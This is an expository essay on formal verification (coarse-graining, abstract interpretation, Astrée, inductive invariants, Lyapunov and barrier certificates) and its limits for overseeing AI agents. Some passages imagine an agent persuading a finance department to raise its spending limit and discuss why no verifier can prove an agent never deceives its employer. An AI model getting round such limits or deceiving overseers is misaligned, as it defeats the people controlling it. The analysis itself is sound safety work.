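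Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail *irrelevant* if it makes no difference to the later detailed behaviour of the system. Under rule 146, for example, they found two pairs of six-cell blocks whose differences soon disappear, so 62 values are enough to represent the 64 possible blocks. Dropping such detail saves some computation, but the remaining rule is as complex as the original.

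A *relevant* detail changes the later cells but not their summary. If the second cell of the starting row in the table above is changed from 1 to 0, the row three steps later is 000 010 111 010 000, which differs from the original in four cells, yet its summary is still 00100. In a longer row, the differences can spread without limit. A complex rule can be reduced to a simple one only by discarding relevant detail, which the coarse rule then cannot predict.

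Even rule 110 has a coarse description that is easy to predict. It groups the cells into blocks of five and summarises each block as 1 if it reads 01010 and as 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so after one coarse step every summary is 0 and stays 0. This is an exact, decidable description of a system whose long-run behaviour is undecidable in general, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial, and the guarantee seems to have no practical use.

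In their more useful example, each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters evolve by rule 110 and the digits by rule 128. No general method can answer every question about the letters, but the digits still follow rule 128 because the letters don't affect them.

To see whether one can expect to find a coarse rule for an arbitrary system, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested 10,000 random automata for each of several numbers of cell values. As the blocks grew, the share of automata with at least one arrangement of cell values in a block that the rule cannot produce approached 100 percent. Each of these automata has a coarse-graining, but only of the trivial sort just described for rule 110.

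*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always find the coarse-graining that gives the most concise description, and that sometimes no concise description exists. One of its examples is a machine that reads along a tape, with the symbol it is currently reading as the summary. The machine's rule is short, but the series of summaries can be any string, including one that cannot be compressed. The paper attributes the successes of physics to special features such as symmetry, conservation laws and averaging. However, a verifier does not need the most concise description, only a coarse rule that is exact and settles the property in question.

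### Quantities that never change

The simplest coarse rule is that the summary stays the same. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car and a 0 is an empty space. At each step, every car with an empty space ahead moves into it, and the others stay put. A ring that starts with 40 cars will always have 40, because each move empties one cell and fills another. Predicting where jams will form is harder and requires more than the number of cars.

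Accountants use conserved quantities too. If a company gives an agent a prepaid card loaded with $10,000 and never tops it up, the balance plus the total spent is always $10,000. As long as the balance cannot go below zero, the agent cannot spend more than $10,000.

### Systems with random steps

Many systems are partly random, and for these the commutation condition has a counterpart that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced. In a *Markov chain*, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and sort the states into groups. The chain is *lumpable* if, for any two groups $A$ and $B$ and any two states $i$ and $i'$ in $A$,

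$$\sum_{j \in B} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \in B} p_{i'j}.$$

The chance of moving to another group must depend only on the current group. The groups then form a smaller Markov chain.

Suppose a server is in one of four states each hour, with these probabilities for the next hour:

| From | Idle | Busy | Restarting | In repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Busy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
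| Restarting | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| In repair | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The server is "up" if it is idle or busy and "down" if it is restarting or in repair. An idle server goes down with probability 0.10, and so does a busy one (0.04 + 0.06). A server that is down comes back up with probability 0.60, whether it is restarting or in repair. The chain is therefore lumpable, and the probabilities of going down and coming back up are enough to calculate that the server is down one seventh of the time in the long run ($0.1/(0.1 + 0.6)$).

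If a busy server starts restarting with probability 0.14 instead of 0.04, and stays busy with probability 0.50 instead of 0.60, it goes down with probability 0.20. That is twice the figure for an idle server, so the chain is no longer lumpable. A server that has just come up after a restart is probably idle and has an 11.7 percent chance of going down in the next hour. One that has just come up after a repair is probably busy and has a 16.7 percent chance. Both servers were down and are now up, so someone who sees only "up" and "down" cannot tell which figure applies.

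The verifier can still prove that the chance of going down in any hour is at most 20 percent. A bound of this kind needs only a simplified model that never understates the risk, not an exact coarse rule.

### Large-scale properties that nobody can decide

Physics textbooks contain many examples of large collections of particles that are simpler than their parts. But some theoretical materials have large-scale properties that are as hard to determine as whether a program halts. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved this for the *spectral gap*, the difference in energy between a material's lowest-energy state and the next one up. This single number largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures.

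Cubitt and colleagues designed interactions between neighbouring particles on a flat lattice so that the lowest-energy state encodes the history of a computation. A tiling pattern places copies of this computation all over the lattice, and each copy that halts adds a little energy. If the computation halts, the extra energy grows with the lattice and leaves a gap of at least 1 (in units of the interaction strength) between the lowest energy and the next; otherwise there is no gap. A method that could determine the gap for every material of this kind would therefore solve the halting problem.

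Simulating larger and larger samples does not solve this problem. A lattice may look gapless at every size below some threshold, then suddenly show a gap. No algorithm can compute that threshold in general, so extrapolation from finite samples must sometimes fail.

Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are highly artificial, and their theorem concerns lattices that grow without limit. They also did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, found a small change that removes the undecidability in a later construction with one-dimensional chains. They added the same term at every site and found that, however weak the term, examining chains up to some fixed length is enough to determine whether there is a spectral gap. Their result covers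 one family of chains and one kind of disturbance, so undecidability in other materials may be more robust.

Sometimes a verifier can provide only half of the guarantees we want. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the gap that doesn't depend on what happens at the material's edges. Its algorithm produces proven upper bounds arbitrarily close to the true gap, but no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. If the gap is smaller than 1, a computation will eventually prove it, but no sound method can prove, for every material with a gap, that the gap exists. Pérez-Acle found the same asymmetry for prohibitions.

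Shiraishi and Matsumoto (2021), in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization*, study whether a system will settle into thermal equilibrium, a question closer to the tank of nitrogen. They summarize the system very coarsely, by an average over all the cells of a long chain. In their construction, some cells run a computation, while most are passive and start in the same state. If the computation halts, a simple machine travels along the chain and flips the passive cells. If it doesn't, they stay as they are. The average therefore depends on what happens in a small part of the chain, and no algorithm can predict it in every case.

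These theorems apply only to systems of unlimited size, but the problem is still hard for finite ones. In *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems*, Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson (2025) show that the corresponding question about long-run averages is then decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. They expect that even quantum computers cannot solve it efficiently.

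Physicists can prove that systems settle into equilibrium if they add assumptions and consider only typical starting states. *Quantum thermalization must occur in translation-invariant systems at high temperature* (Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi, 2025) proves this for large quantum systems in which the same local interactions apply everywhere, the temperature is high and no two energy differences are equal. The result is limited to typical states because Shiraishi and Matsumoto had shown that no general procedure can decide the question for every specific state. Such a theorem does not protect against someone who deliberately picks an untypical state, as the imaginary Maxwell's demon would by sorting gas molecules one by one.

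### Agents whose small decisions have large effects

An exact coarse rule is possible when the discarded detail does not affect the coarse variables, so coarseness alone is not enough to make a property provable. No molecule in the tank can open the valve, whereas one local event in Shiraishi and Matsumoto's chain changes almost every cell.

An AI agent is more like the chain. One sentence in an email may affect a detail, such as which of two suppliers it chooses, or something larger, such as whether it signs a five-year contract. Even the agent's total spending fails the commutation condition. Two agents that have each spent 4,000 dollars have the same summary, but one may spend 10 dollars next and the other 5,000. No exact rule can therefore give the next total from the current one, although a payment service can still keep the total below a limit.

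Averaging over many agents helps less than averaging over molecules, because it works well only if the individual contributions are nearly independent. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each copy's daily spending has a standard deviation of 100 dollars. If the copies are independent, their average spending has a standard deviation of 1 dollar. If the correlation between any two copies is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32 dollars, and adding more copies hardly reduces it. A correlation of this size would not be surprising, because copies of one model that receive the same misleading email may well make the same mistake.

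A company would do better to copy the automaton of letters and digits. A spending limit can hold however complicated the agent's reasoning is, as long as that reasoning can't affect the limit. It can affect the limit if the agent can email the finance department and persuade someone to raise it.

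## How can a simplified model prove something about the full system?

No exact rule predicts an agent's next spending total from its current one, but a verifier can use a looser model that allows many possible next totals. Suppose the agent's payment code blocks any payment that would bring the total above 10,000 dollars. The model tracks only the total, $t$, which at each step can stay the same or rise to any amount up to 10,000. Every purchase the agent can make corresponds to a step in the model, and no sequence of these steps takes $t$ above 10,000, so the agent can't spend more than 10,000 dollars.

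A simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system, and possibly others, is an *over-approximation*. If we treat the system, the model and the bad outcomes as sets of runs, the argument is

$$\text{System} \subseteq \text{Model} \;\;\text{and}\;\; \text{Model} \cap \text{Bad} = \varnothing \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{System} \cap \text{Bad} = \varnothing.$$

A verifier can build such a model from any summary function $f$. The model has a step from summary $a$ to summary $b$ whenever at least one detailed state with summary $a$ can move to one with summary $b$. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call this existential abstraction in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). If detailed states with the same summary can move to states with different summaries, the model has several possible next steps from that summary.

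The argument stays sound if the model includes behaviour that never occurs, but it can become unsound if the model omits behaviour that does occur, however rarely. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2010), give the example of a program that reads an external voltage. An analyst who doesn't know the voltage's range can assume that it may take any value that fits in the hardware register.

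### "Never" carries over, but "can" does not

Suppose the company wants to show that its agent never spends more than 8,000 dollars. The model contains a run that reaches 10,000, but the real agent may buy only stationery and stop at 500. In that case the bad run is a *false alarm*. A verifier that rejects every system whose model contains a bad run is still sound, but it will reject this agent even though the agent stays under the limit.

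Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Their model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, the model has a step from "go" to "go", so it can stay there forever. The real light always returns to red, but this can't be proved from the model. If something eventually happens in every run of an over-approximation, it also eventually happens in the real system. But merging states often creates endless loops that the real system lacks.

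### Abstract interpretation

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of over-approximation for programs, which they called *abstract interpretation*. It connects sets of program states with short descriptions, such as "$x$ is even" or "$x$ is between 1 and 7". The abstraction map $\alpha$ turns a set of states into the most precise description available. The concretisation map $\gamma$ turns a description into the set of all states that fit it. If the descriptions are intervals of whole numbers, then $\alpha(\{1,4,7\}) = [1,7]$ and $\gamma([1,7]) = \{1,2,3,4,5,6,7\}$, which includes four numbers that were not in the original set.

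The two maps must fit together. For every set of states $X$ and every description $a$,

$$\alpha(X) \sqsubseteq a \quad\text{if and only if}\quad X \subseteq \gamma(a),$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "is at least as precise as". In other words, a description covers all of $X$ exactly when it is $\alpha(X)$ or something vaguer.

The analyser also needs an abstract version of each program step. Write $F(X)$ for the set of states that the program can reach in one step from $X$. An abstract step $F^{\#}$ is sound if

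$$F(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(F^{\#}(a)) \quad\text{for every description } a.$$

The analyser starts with a description of the initial states. It then applies the abstract step and merges the result into the description, repeating these two operations until the description stops changing. The final description covers every state that the program can reach.

Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step. An analyser can prove that it never equals 7 using only the descriptions "even", "odd" and "either". The counter starts even, and an even number plus 2 is even, so the description doesn't change and the analysis is finished. Since 7 is odd, the counter never equals 7, however long it runs.

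With intervals, the same analysis would never finish, because the description grows from $[0,0]$ to $[0,2]$ to $[0,4]$ and so on. *Widening* makes it finish by replacing a bound that keeps moving with a much looser one, such as infinity. The description becomes $[0,\infty)$ and stops changing, because adding 2 to any number in that interval gives another number in it. This proves that the counter never equals −2, which parity cannot show, but it does not rule out 7. An analyser that tracks both parity and intervals can rule out both values.

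### What an abstraction leaves out

Suppose $x$ is between 0 and 10 and a program executes $y := x$. Then $x - y$ is always 0. An analyser that uses intervals records that $x$ and $y are both in $[0,10]$, but not that they are equal, so it calculates that $x - y$ is in $[-10,10]$. If the program then divides by $x - y + 1$, the analyser warns of a possible division by zero, although the divisor is always 1.

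The same weakness affects the program that makes at most 100 payments of 50 dollars each. The loop's test limits the number of payments, but if the analyser merges the results of all the rounds, it loses track of how the total depends on that number and finds no limit on the total. Analysing each of the 100 rounds separately avoids this but takes more work.

Another remedy is to describe how variables relate to each other. *Octagons* are sets of constraints of the form $\pm x \pm y \le c$. After $y := x$, the constraints $x - y \le 0$ and $y - x \le 0$ hold, so the difference is 0. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) applies octagons to a program whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but may change only by a limited amount at each step. The output stays between −128 and 128 too, but intervals alone cannot prove any useful bound on it. Octagons with widening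 prove that it stays between −261 and 261, a range about twice as wide as necessary but narrow enough to prove that the program has no run-time errors.

Some abstractions leave out the order of events. A list of every state an agent can reach might include both "manager has approved" and "payment sent". As Bertrane and colleagues explain, such a list cannot show that one state always comes before the other. To prove that approval always comes first, the verifier would have to record in each state whether the manager has approved.

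### Matching a system step by step

For a model that someone has designed by hand, the verifier needs a proof that it really covers every behaviour of the system. A *simulation relation* provides one. It is a set of pairs, each consisting of a system state $s$ and a model state $m$, that meets these requirements:

- Every initial state of the system has a partner among the initial states of the model.
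- Paired states look the same to an observer.
- If $s$ can move to $s'$, then $m$ can move to some $m'$ that is paired with $s'$.

The model can then follow the system forever, one step at a time. In the payment example, each state of the agent is paired with the total it has spent so far. The verifier only has to examine single steps, not whole runs. Girard and Pappas (2007) write in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* that, for finite systems, this is much easier than comparing the two sets of runs directly.

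Physical systems rarely match a simpler model exactly, so Girard and Pappas allow paired states to differ, as long as the distance between their observed outputs never exceeds a proven bound $\delta$. If the model always stays more than $\delta$ away from the unsafe region, the system never enters it. To prove the bound, they look for a function of the two states that is always at least as large as the observed distance. For every move the system can make, the model must have a move that keeps this function from increasing.

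Girard and Pappas tested the method on a system of equations with 100 variables. A model with 6 variables took less than a second to analyse, but its error bound was too large to prove that the system was safe. A model with 10 variables proved it safe in about 4 seconds, while calculating the reachable states of the full system took 51 seconds. They point out that a larger safety margin would have allowed a smaller model. But the verifier still needs the equations of the full system, because the error bound depends on them.

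### Refining a model that is too coarse

When a model produces a bad run, the verifier has to find out whether the real system can do the same. Clarke and colleagues automated this with a loop called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*:

1. Build a coarse model and check whether it has the property. If it does, so does the system.
2. Otherwise, take a bad run of the model and trace it through the real system. If a real run follows it, report the error.
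3. If none does, split one of the model's states so that this bad run disappears, and return to the check in step 1.

One of their examples has twelve states, which the model groups as 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. The model has a run that passes through all four groups. In the real system, the only state in the third group that can be reached along this path is 9, and 9 has no step to the fourth group. The model allowed that step because state 7 has one, although the system never gets to state 7. Splitting the third group to separate 7 from 9 removes the false alarm.

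Finding the split that keeps the model as small as possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that may split more than necessary. The loop always ends for a finite system, because a group with only one state cannot be split further, but in the worst case the model grows as large as the system.

The method found a previously unnoticed error in a Fujitsu multimedia processor after simplifying 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and refining the model three times. Two existing verification tools had failed on the design, whose description still had about 10,600 lines of code after Fujitsu's engineers had simplified it by hand.

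Refinement can only split states in ways its designers have provided for. Cousot and colleagues give the example of digital filters, which smooth a stream of sensor readings. The possible values of a filter's memory rotate and shrink slightly at each step. If the analyser bounds them with a box, one corner of the rotated box always sticks out of the original, so neither intervals nor octagons give a stable bound. An ellipse does, but a procedure that uses only failed boxes would have to generate both the ellipse and the algorithms for calculating with it.

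### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control software

Cousot and colleagues developed ellipses for Astrée, an analyser that tries to prove that a program written in C has no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, numbers too large for their type or attempts to read beyond the end of an array. In November 2003 it proved this for the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, as reported in École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC. Cousot and colleagues later gave these figures for large control programs:

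| Lines of C | Analysis time | Memory | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 46 min | 599 MB | 0 |
| 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 1.3 GB | 0 |
| 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 2.2 GB | 0 |

Getting to zero alarms can take a lot of work. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas describe a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first one raised 467 alarms.

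In a companion paper, *Astrée* (2007), the same engineers, Delmas and Souyris, explain how they dealt with these alarms. Some arose because Astrée widened too often in one frequently used piece of code. Astrée's developers added an option to widen half as often, which left 327 alarms. Many others came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. These entries always differ, but Astrée was analysing all positions in the table at once. When the engineers set it to analyse each position separately, only 11 alarms remained.

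At least one of these alarms was genuine. The program checked that two inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the inputs could change between the check and the division. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

They had to investigate every alarm because Astrée assumes that a program stops at its first error. If a program computes $1/x$ twice and $x$ may be 0, Astrée warns only about the first division. An unresolved alarm can therefore hide others. Souyris and Delmas also stress that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe, since a flight-control program could still steer an aircraft into the ground.

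### When a small abstraction is enough

Astrée's success depended on knowing exactly what each step of the program does. Astrée follows the international C standard and the details of the particular machine, including how the machine rounds. Such details can decide whether a proof is valid. On a machine whose 32-bit integers jump from the largest positive value to the most negative one, the counter that goes up by 2 eventually reaches −2. The parity proof still holds there, but the interval proof fails because it assumed that numbers can grow without limit.

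The property must also concern something the abstraction keeps. Most run-time errors occur when a variable leaves its permitted range, and intervals record the range of values each variable can take. Octagons take more computation, so Astrée applies them only to small groups of related variables, typically three or four at a time.

The programs were unusually easy to analyse. Software tools had generated most of the code from higher-level designs, with short loops and a fixed schedule. Astrée does not accept programs that request memory as they run or that call themselves without limit. It also uses a limit on how long the program runs, since flights end. In one example, exact arithmetic would keep a variable between −20 and 20, but rounding errors could make it grow by about one part in eight million at each tick of the program's clock. Astrée proves that the variable stays below 30.72 over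 the permitted 3.6 million ticks.

Outside such favourable conditions, a sound verifier rejects many good programs. École Normale Supérieure puts the typical false-alarm rate of general-purpose analysers at 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1 percent would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. The successor project AstréeA targeted an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines that runs several tasks at once. After four years of work, the first prototype could analyse the whole program, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a page of the French national research agency (ANR).

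Undecidability makes it impossible to eliminate imprecision for every program. Delmas and Souyris warn that even when an analyser is precise enough for one program, any change to that program can make the analyser too imprecise again, and the analyser's developers may then have to adapt it.

### AI systems whose steps nobody can interpret

The individual operations of a neural network are as well defined as those of a C program, and an analyser can pass intervals through its layers too. The difficulty is connecting those intervals to the property being proved. To prove that an agent never deceives its employer, a verifier would need a description "deceptive" and a map $\gamma$ that gives the exact set of states it covers, and nobody knows how to write that map.

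Describing a language model as something that may produce any text at all is certainly sound. Moon and Varshney's containment proof makes an equally cautious assumption about the AI's actions. That description is enough if software outside the model enforces the spending limit, but it can't prove that the agent will never persuade the finance department to raise the limit. "Any text" includes a persuasive email, so the analysis raises an alarm for every agent that can send email, regardless of the agent's character.

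Refinement gets stuck at this point. Clarke and colleagues can tell that a bad run is a false alarm because they compute all the real states that could follow it. With an AI agent, a verifier may confirm an alarm by finding an input that makes the agent send such an email, but a failed search does not show that none exists. To exclude the email from the model, the verifier would need a proven fact about the network, which it lacked from the start.

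People use simpler models of AI systems, such as "it follows its instructions". These can predict behaviour well without being over-approximations. If a model correctly predicts 99.9 percent of an agent's actions, a proof about the model does not cover the remaining 1 in 1,000.

Programs that an AI writes are a more promising case. An overseer can insist on code that meets restrictions like Astrée's and reject anything that raises an alarm. A sound analyser's proof is valid no matter how capable the program's author is. The AI can rewrite a rejected program until it passes, so the AI does most of the extra work that false alarms create.

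## How can one function of the state rule out failure at every later time?

A payment agent's total spending stays below 10,000 dollars because it starts at zero and no single payment can take it from a permitted value to a forbidden one. Checking the starting total and the effect of any single payment is therefore enough to cover every later moment. Many proofs about systems too complicated to simulate have this form.

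### Inductive invariants

An *inductive invariant* is a condition on the state that proves a system never fails. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is true in every initial state.
- Every possible step from a state where it is true leads to another state where it is true.
- It is false in every failed state.

The verifier never has to list the states that the system can reach. But a condition can be true at all times and still not meet the second requirement. Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, gives an example, shown here with the two variables exchanged. A program starts with $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and then repeats the update

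$$(x, y) := (x + y,\; y + x).$$

The pairs are (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and so on, so $x$ is always at least 1. To prove this by induction, we would have to show that $x \ge 1$ before an update implies $x \ge 1$ after it, but this implication fails because the update takes (1, −1) to (0, 0). The program never reaches (1, −1), but the condition $x \ge 1$ does not exclude it.

Adding the condition $y \ge 0$ solves the problem. If $x \ge 1$ and $y \ge 0$, then $x + y \ge 1$, so both conditions still hold after the update, and together they are inductive. We can't prove $y \ge 0$ first and then use it, because it is not inductive on its own either. The state (−1, 0) satisfies it but leads to (−1, −1), which does not.

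The same thing happens with payments that a bank settles days after the agent's code approves them. Suppose the code approves a payment only if it keeps the total paid and pending at or below 10,000 dollars. "At most 10,000 paid" is true but not inductive, since a state with 9,000 paid and 5,000 pending satisfies it and can lead to 14,000 paid. "At most 10,000 paid and pending combined" is inductive, because settling a payment only moves money from pending to paid.

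Every system that never fails has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. Describing that set may be as hard as simulating the system, so the verifier looks for a looser, simpler condition that still excludes failure. For hardware designs, Bradley's algorithm IC3 automates this search. It uses a solver to find a state, like (1, −1), that has the desired property but can lose it in one step, and then searches for a condition that rules this state out. Levent Erkok works through the same example in the documentation of SBV, a programming library for such solvers, and writes that finding the right invariant for a loop "remains an art".

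### Energy that never rises

In a continuous system, the counterpart of an inductive invariant is a *positively invariant set*, as *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) explains. Once the state is in such a set, it stays there. The verifier checks the direction in which the state is moving, because a continuous system has no next step to check.

Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and the system is at rest when $x = 0$. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that it is stable, meaning that it stays as close to rest as we like if it starts close enough. The proof needs a function $V$ of the state, now called a *Lyapunov function*. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, state the conditions for the whole state space:

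$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0 \;\text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x) \to \infty \;\text{ as }\; \|x\| \to \infty.$$

$\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system runs. Since $V$ never rises, the state can never enter a region where $V$ is higher than it was at the start. The last condition ensures that the set of states still allowed is bounded.

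For a pendulum with friction, the energy plays the part of $V$. Take a one-kilogram weight on a light one-metre rod, with angle $\theta$ from the vertical, angular velocity $\omega$ and friction coefficient $c > 0$. Then

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -9.8 \sin\theta - c\,\omega, \qquad V = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + 9.8\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

$$\dot V = \omega\dot\omega + 9.8\,\omega\sin\theta = -c\,\omega^2 \le 0.$$

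If we release the pendulum from rest at 60 degrees, its energy is 4.9 joules and can only fall. The pendulum will therefore never swing beyond 60 degrees or turn faster than about 3.1 radians per second. We can conclude this without solving the equations of motion or knowing how strong the friction is.

Energy does not meet the last of Lyapunov's conditions, because it is the same after a full turn. If a pendulum is pushed hard enough to go over the top, this argument limits its speed but not the number of turns it makes.

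A 1961 theorem by Joseph LaSalle helps prove that the pendulum comes to rest. Falling energy alone doesn't prove this, because $\dot V$ is zero for an instant whenever the pendulum changes direction. The theorem implies that the pendulum approaches a motion along which $\dot V$ stays zero, and below the top the only such motion is hanging still. So one function can prove a safety property and also show where the system ends up.

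### Barrier certificates

Often it doesn't matter whether a system settles down, as long as it avoids some unsafe region. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, adapted Lyapunov's idea to this problem. In the simplest version, a *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ with

$$B(x) \le 0 \;\text{ at the start}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \;\text{ in the unsafe region}, \qquad \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, d) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } x \text{ and } d.$$

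The disturbance $d$ stands for anything the verifier can't predict, as long as it stays within a known range. Because $B$ starts at zero or below and never rises, the system cannot reach the unsafe region. Engineers also use such functions to build safety filters, which override a controller's command if it would carry the system across the barrier.

Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem is false as stated. It imposes the third condition, that $B$ never rises, only where $B = 0$, since the system can only cross the barrier there. Suppose $x$ starts at −1 and increases at rate 1, the unsafe state is $x = 1$, and $B(x) = x^3$. Then $B$ changes at rate $3x^2$, which is 0 at the only point where $B = 0$. All the conditions hold, yet the system becomes unsafe after two units of time. Requiring $B$ to fall strictly wherever it is 0 repairs the theorem.

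A certificate is worth no more than the theorem behind it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, guard against such mistakes by proving the theorems they rely on in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. One of their examples is the system

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1 + \cos x_1)x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1,$$

which starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed the controls $u_0 = -x_1/(1 + x_1^2)$ and $u_1 = -x_2/(1 + x_2^2)$ and a barrier equivalent to $B = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, which is zero on a circle of radius 1. The starting region is inside the circle and the unsafe disc is outside it. Write $p$ for the product $x_1x_2$. On the circle, where $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, $B$ falls at the rate

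$$\frac{2 + 4p^2}{2 + p^2} \;-\; \frac{(7 - x_1^2)\,p}{5} \;+\; 0.4\,(1 + \cos x_1)\,x_2^2.$$

The first term is at least 1. The second is at least −0.7, because $p$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on the circle, and the last is never negative. So $B$ falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the system can't cross it.

### Systems with random steps

In a partly random system, failure may be possible but very unlikely. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) introduced a version of the method that bounds its probability. For a system that moves in steps, the function $B$ must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most $\gamma$ at the start, and must not rise on average:

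$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \le B(x_k).$$

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $\gamma$. If we stop every run when it becomes unsafe or reaches some deadline, the average of $B$ at that point is still at most $\gamma$. $B$ is at least 1 for runs that became unsafe and at least 0 for the others, so the share of unsafe runs can't exceed $\gamma$. Because this bound is the same for every deadline, it also holds without one.

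Suppose a support agent starts with five open tickets. At each step the number falls by one with probability 0.6 or rises by one with probability 0.4, and the agent stops when no tickets are left. We count 25 open tickets as failure. Let $B(n) = 1.5^{\,n-25}$ for $n$ open tickets. This is 1 at 25 tickets, and its average after one step is

$$0.6 \times 1.5^{\,n-26} + 0.4 \times 1.5^{\,n-24} = (0.4 + 0.6) \times 1.5^{\,n-25} = B(n).$$

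The chance of failure is therefore at most $B(5) = 1.5^{-20}$, or about 0.030 percent. The exact chance is 0.026 percent. Sampled runs could also be used to estimate this chance, but only with a stated confidence, and seeing even a few failures would take many thousands of runs.

The bound depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If tickets are as likely to arrive as to be closed, the chance of failure is 20 percent.

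If the agent waits for new tickets instead of stopping when none are left, $B$ rises slightly on average whenever the queue is empty. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows an average rise of up to $c$ per step and bounds the probability of failure within $T$ steps by $\gamma + cT$. Here $c$ is about 0.0000079, so the bound for 1,000 steps is about 0.8 percent. No useful bound can hold for all time, because a queue that never closes will eventually reach 25.

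These bounds can be looser than necessary. Chen, Li and Yin (2025) point out in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* that the usual conditions also restrict, unnecessarily, how $B$ behaves in unsafe states. Their weaker conditions give tighter bounds.

### Hard to find, easier to check

Mathematicians have proved that a Lyapunov function always exists for large classes of stable systems. But as Alfarano and colleagues note, these theorems don't show how to find one, and more than a century after Lyapunov there is still no general method. Checking a proposed function is usually much easier, because the conditions are inequalities about single states and don't involve the system's future. A weak verifier can therefore accept a function from any source, including a guess or an untrusted program.

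If the equations and the function are polynomials, the verifier can use a *sum of squares*. Suppose $\dot x = -x + y$ and $\dot y = -y/2$, and someone proposes $V = x^2 + y^2$. Then

$$-\dot V = 2x^2 - 2xy + y^2 = x^2 + (x - y)^2.$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so $V$ never rises. Anyone can check the second equality by multiplying out. Computers can also search for a suitable $V$ by leaving its coefficients open and using *semidefinite programming*, an efficient optimisation method, to look for values that make both $V$ and $-\dot V$ sums of squares. Prajna and Jadbabaie use the same technique for barrier certificates. For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation it needs grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But Alfarano and colleagues report that in practice these tools need a lot of resources and fail beyond a few variables.

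The search also uses rounded arithmetic. *Pegasus* (2020), which describes a tool for generating invariants, reports that barrier certificates found this way are often numerically inaccurate. The verifier must therefore check the final function exactly.

Checking a proposed function can still be hard. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking is co-NP-complete when the function is a neural network made of linear pieces. A single state where a condition fails refutes a wrong function, but no known algorithm quickly confirms every correct one. When Alfarano and colleagues gave two checkers functions that were correct by construction, the checkers confirmed 83 and 90 percent within ten minutes, and 94 and 95 percent within an hour. They ran out of time on the rest but rejected none.

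### Functions proposed by neural networks

Since a guess can come from any source, researchers have trained neural networks to make it. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller together with a network that served as the Lyapunov function. They then used a solver to search for states that violated Lyapunov's conditions, added those states to the training data, and repeated the process until the solver found no more.

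Alfarano and colleagues instead trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to produce a formula for $V$ from a system's equations. To make training examples, they first chose a random $V$ and then constructed systems whose motion combines a part that lowers $V$ with a part that leaves it unchanged, so that $V$ can't rise. On 1,500 polynomial systems that an existing sum-of-squares tool could solve, their best model found a valid function for 84 percent. Master's students given similar problems solved about 9 percent.

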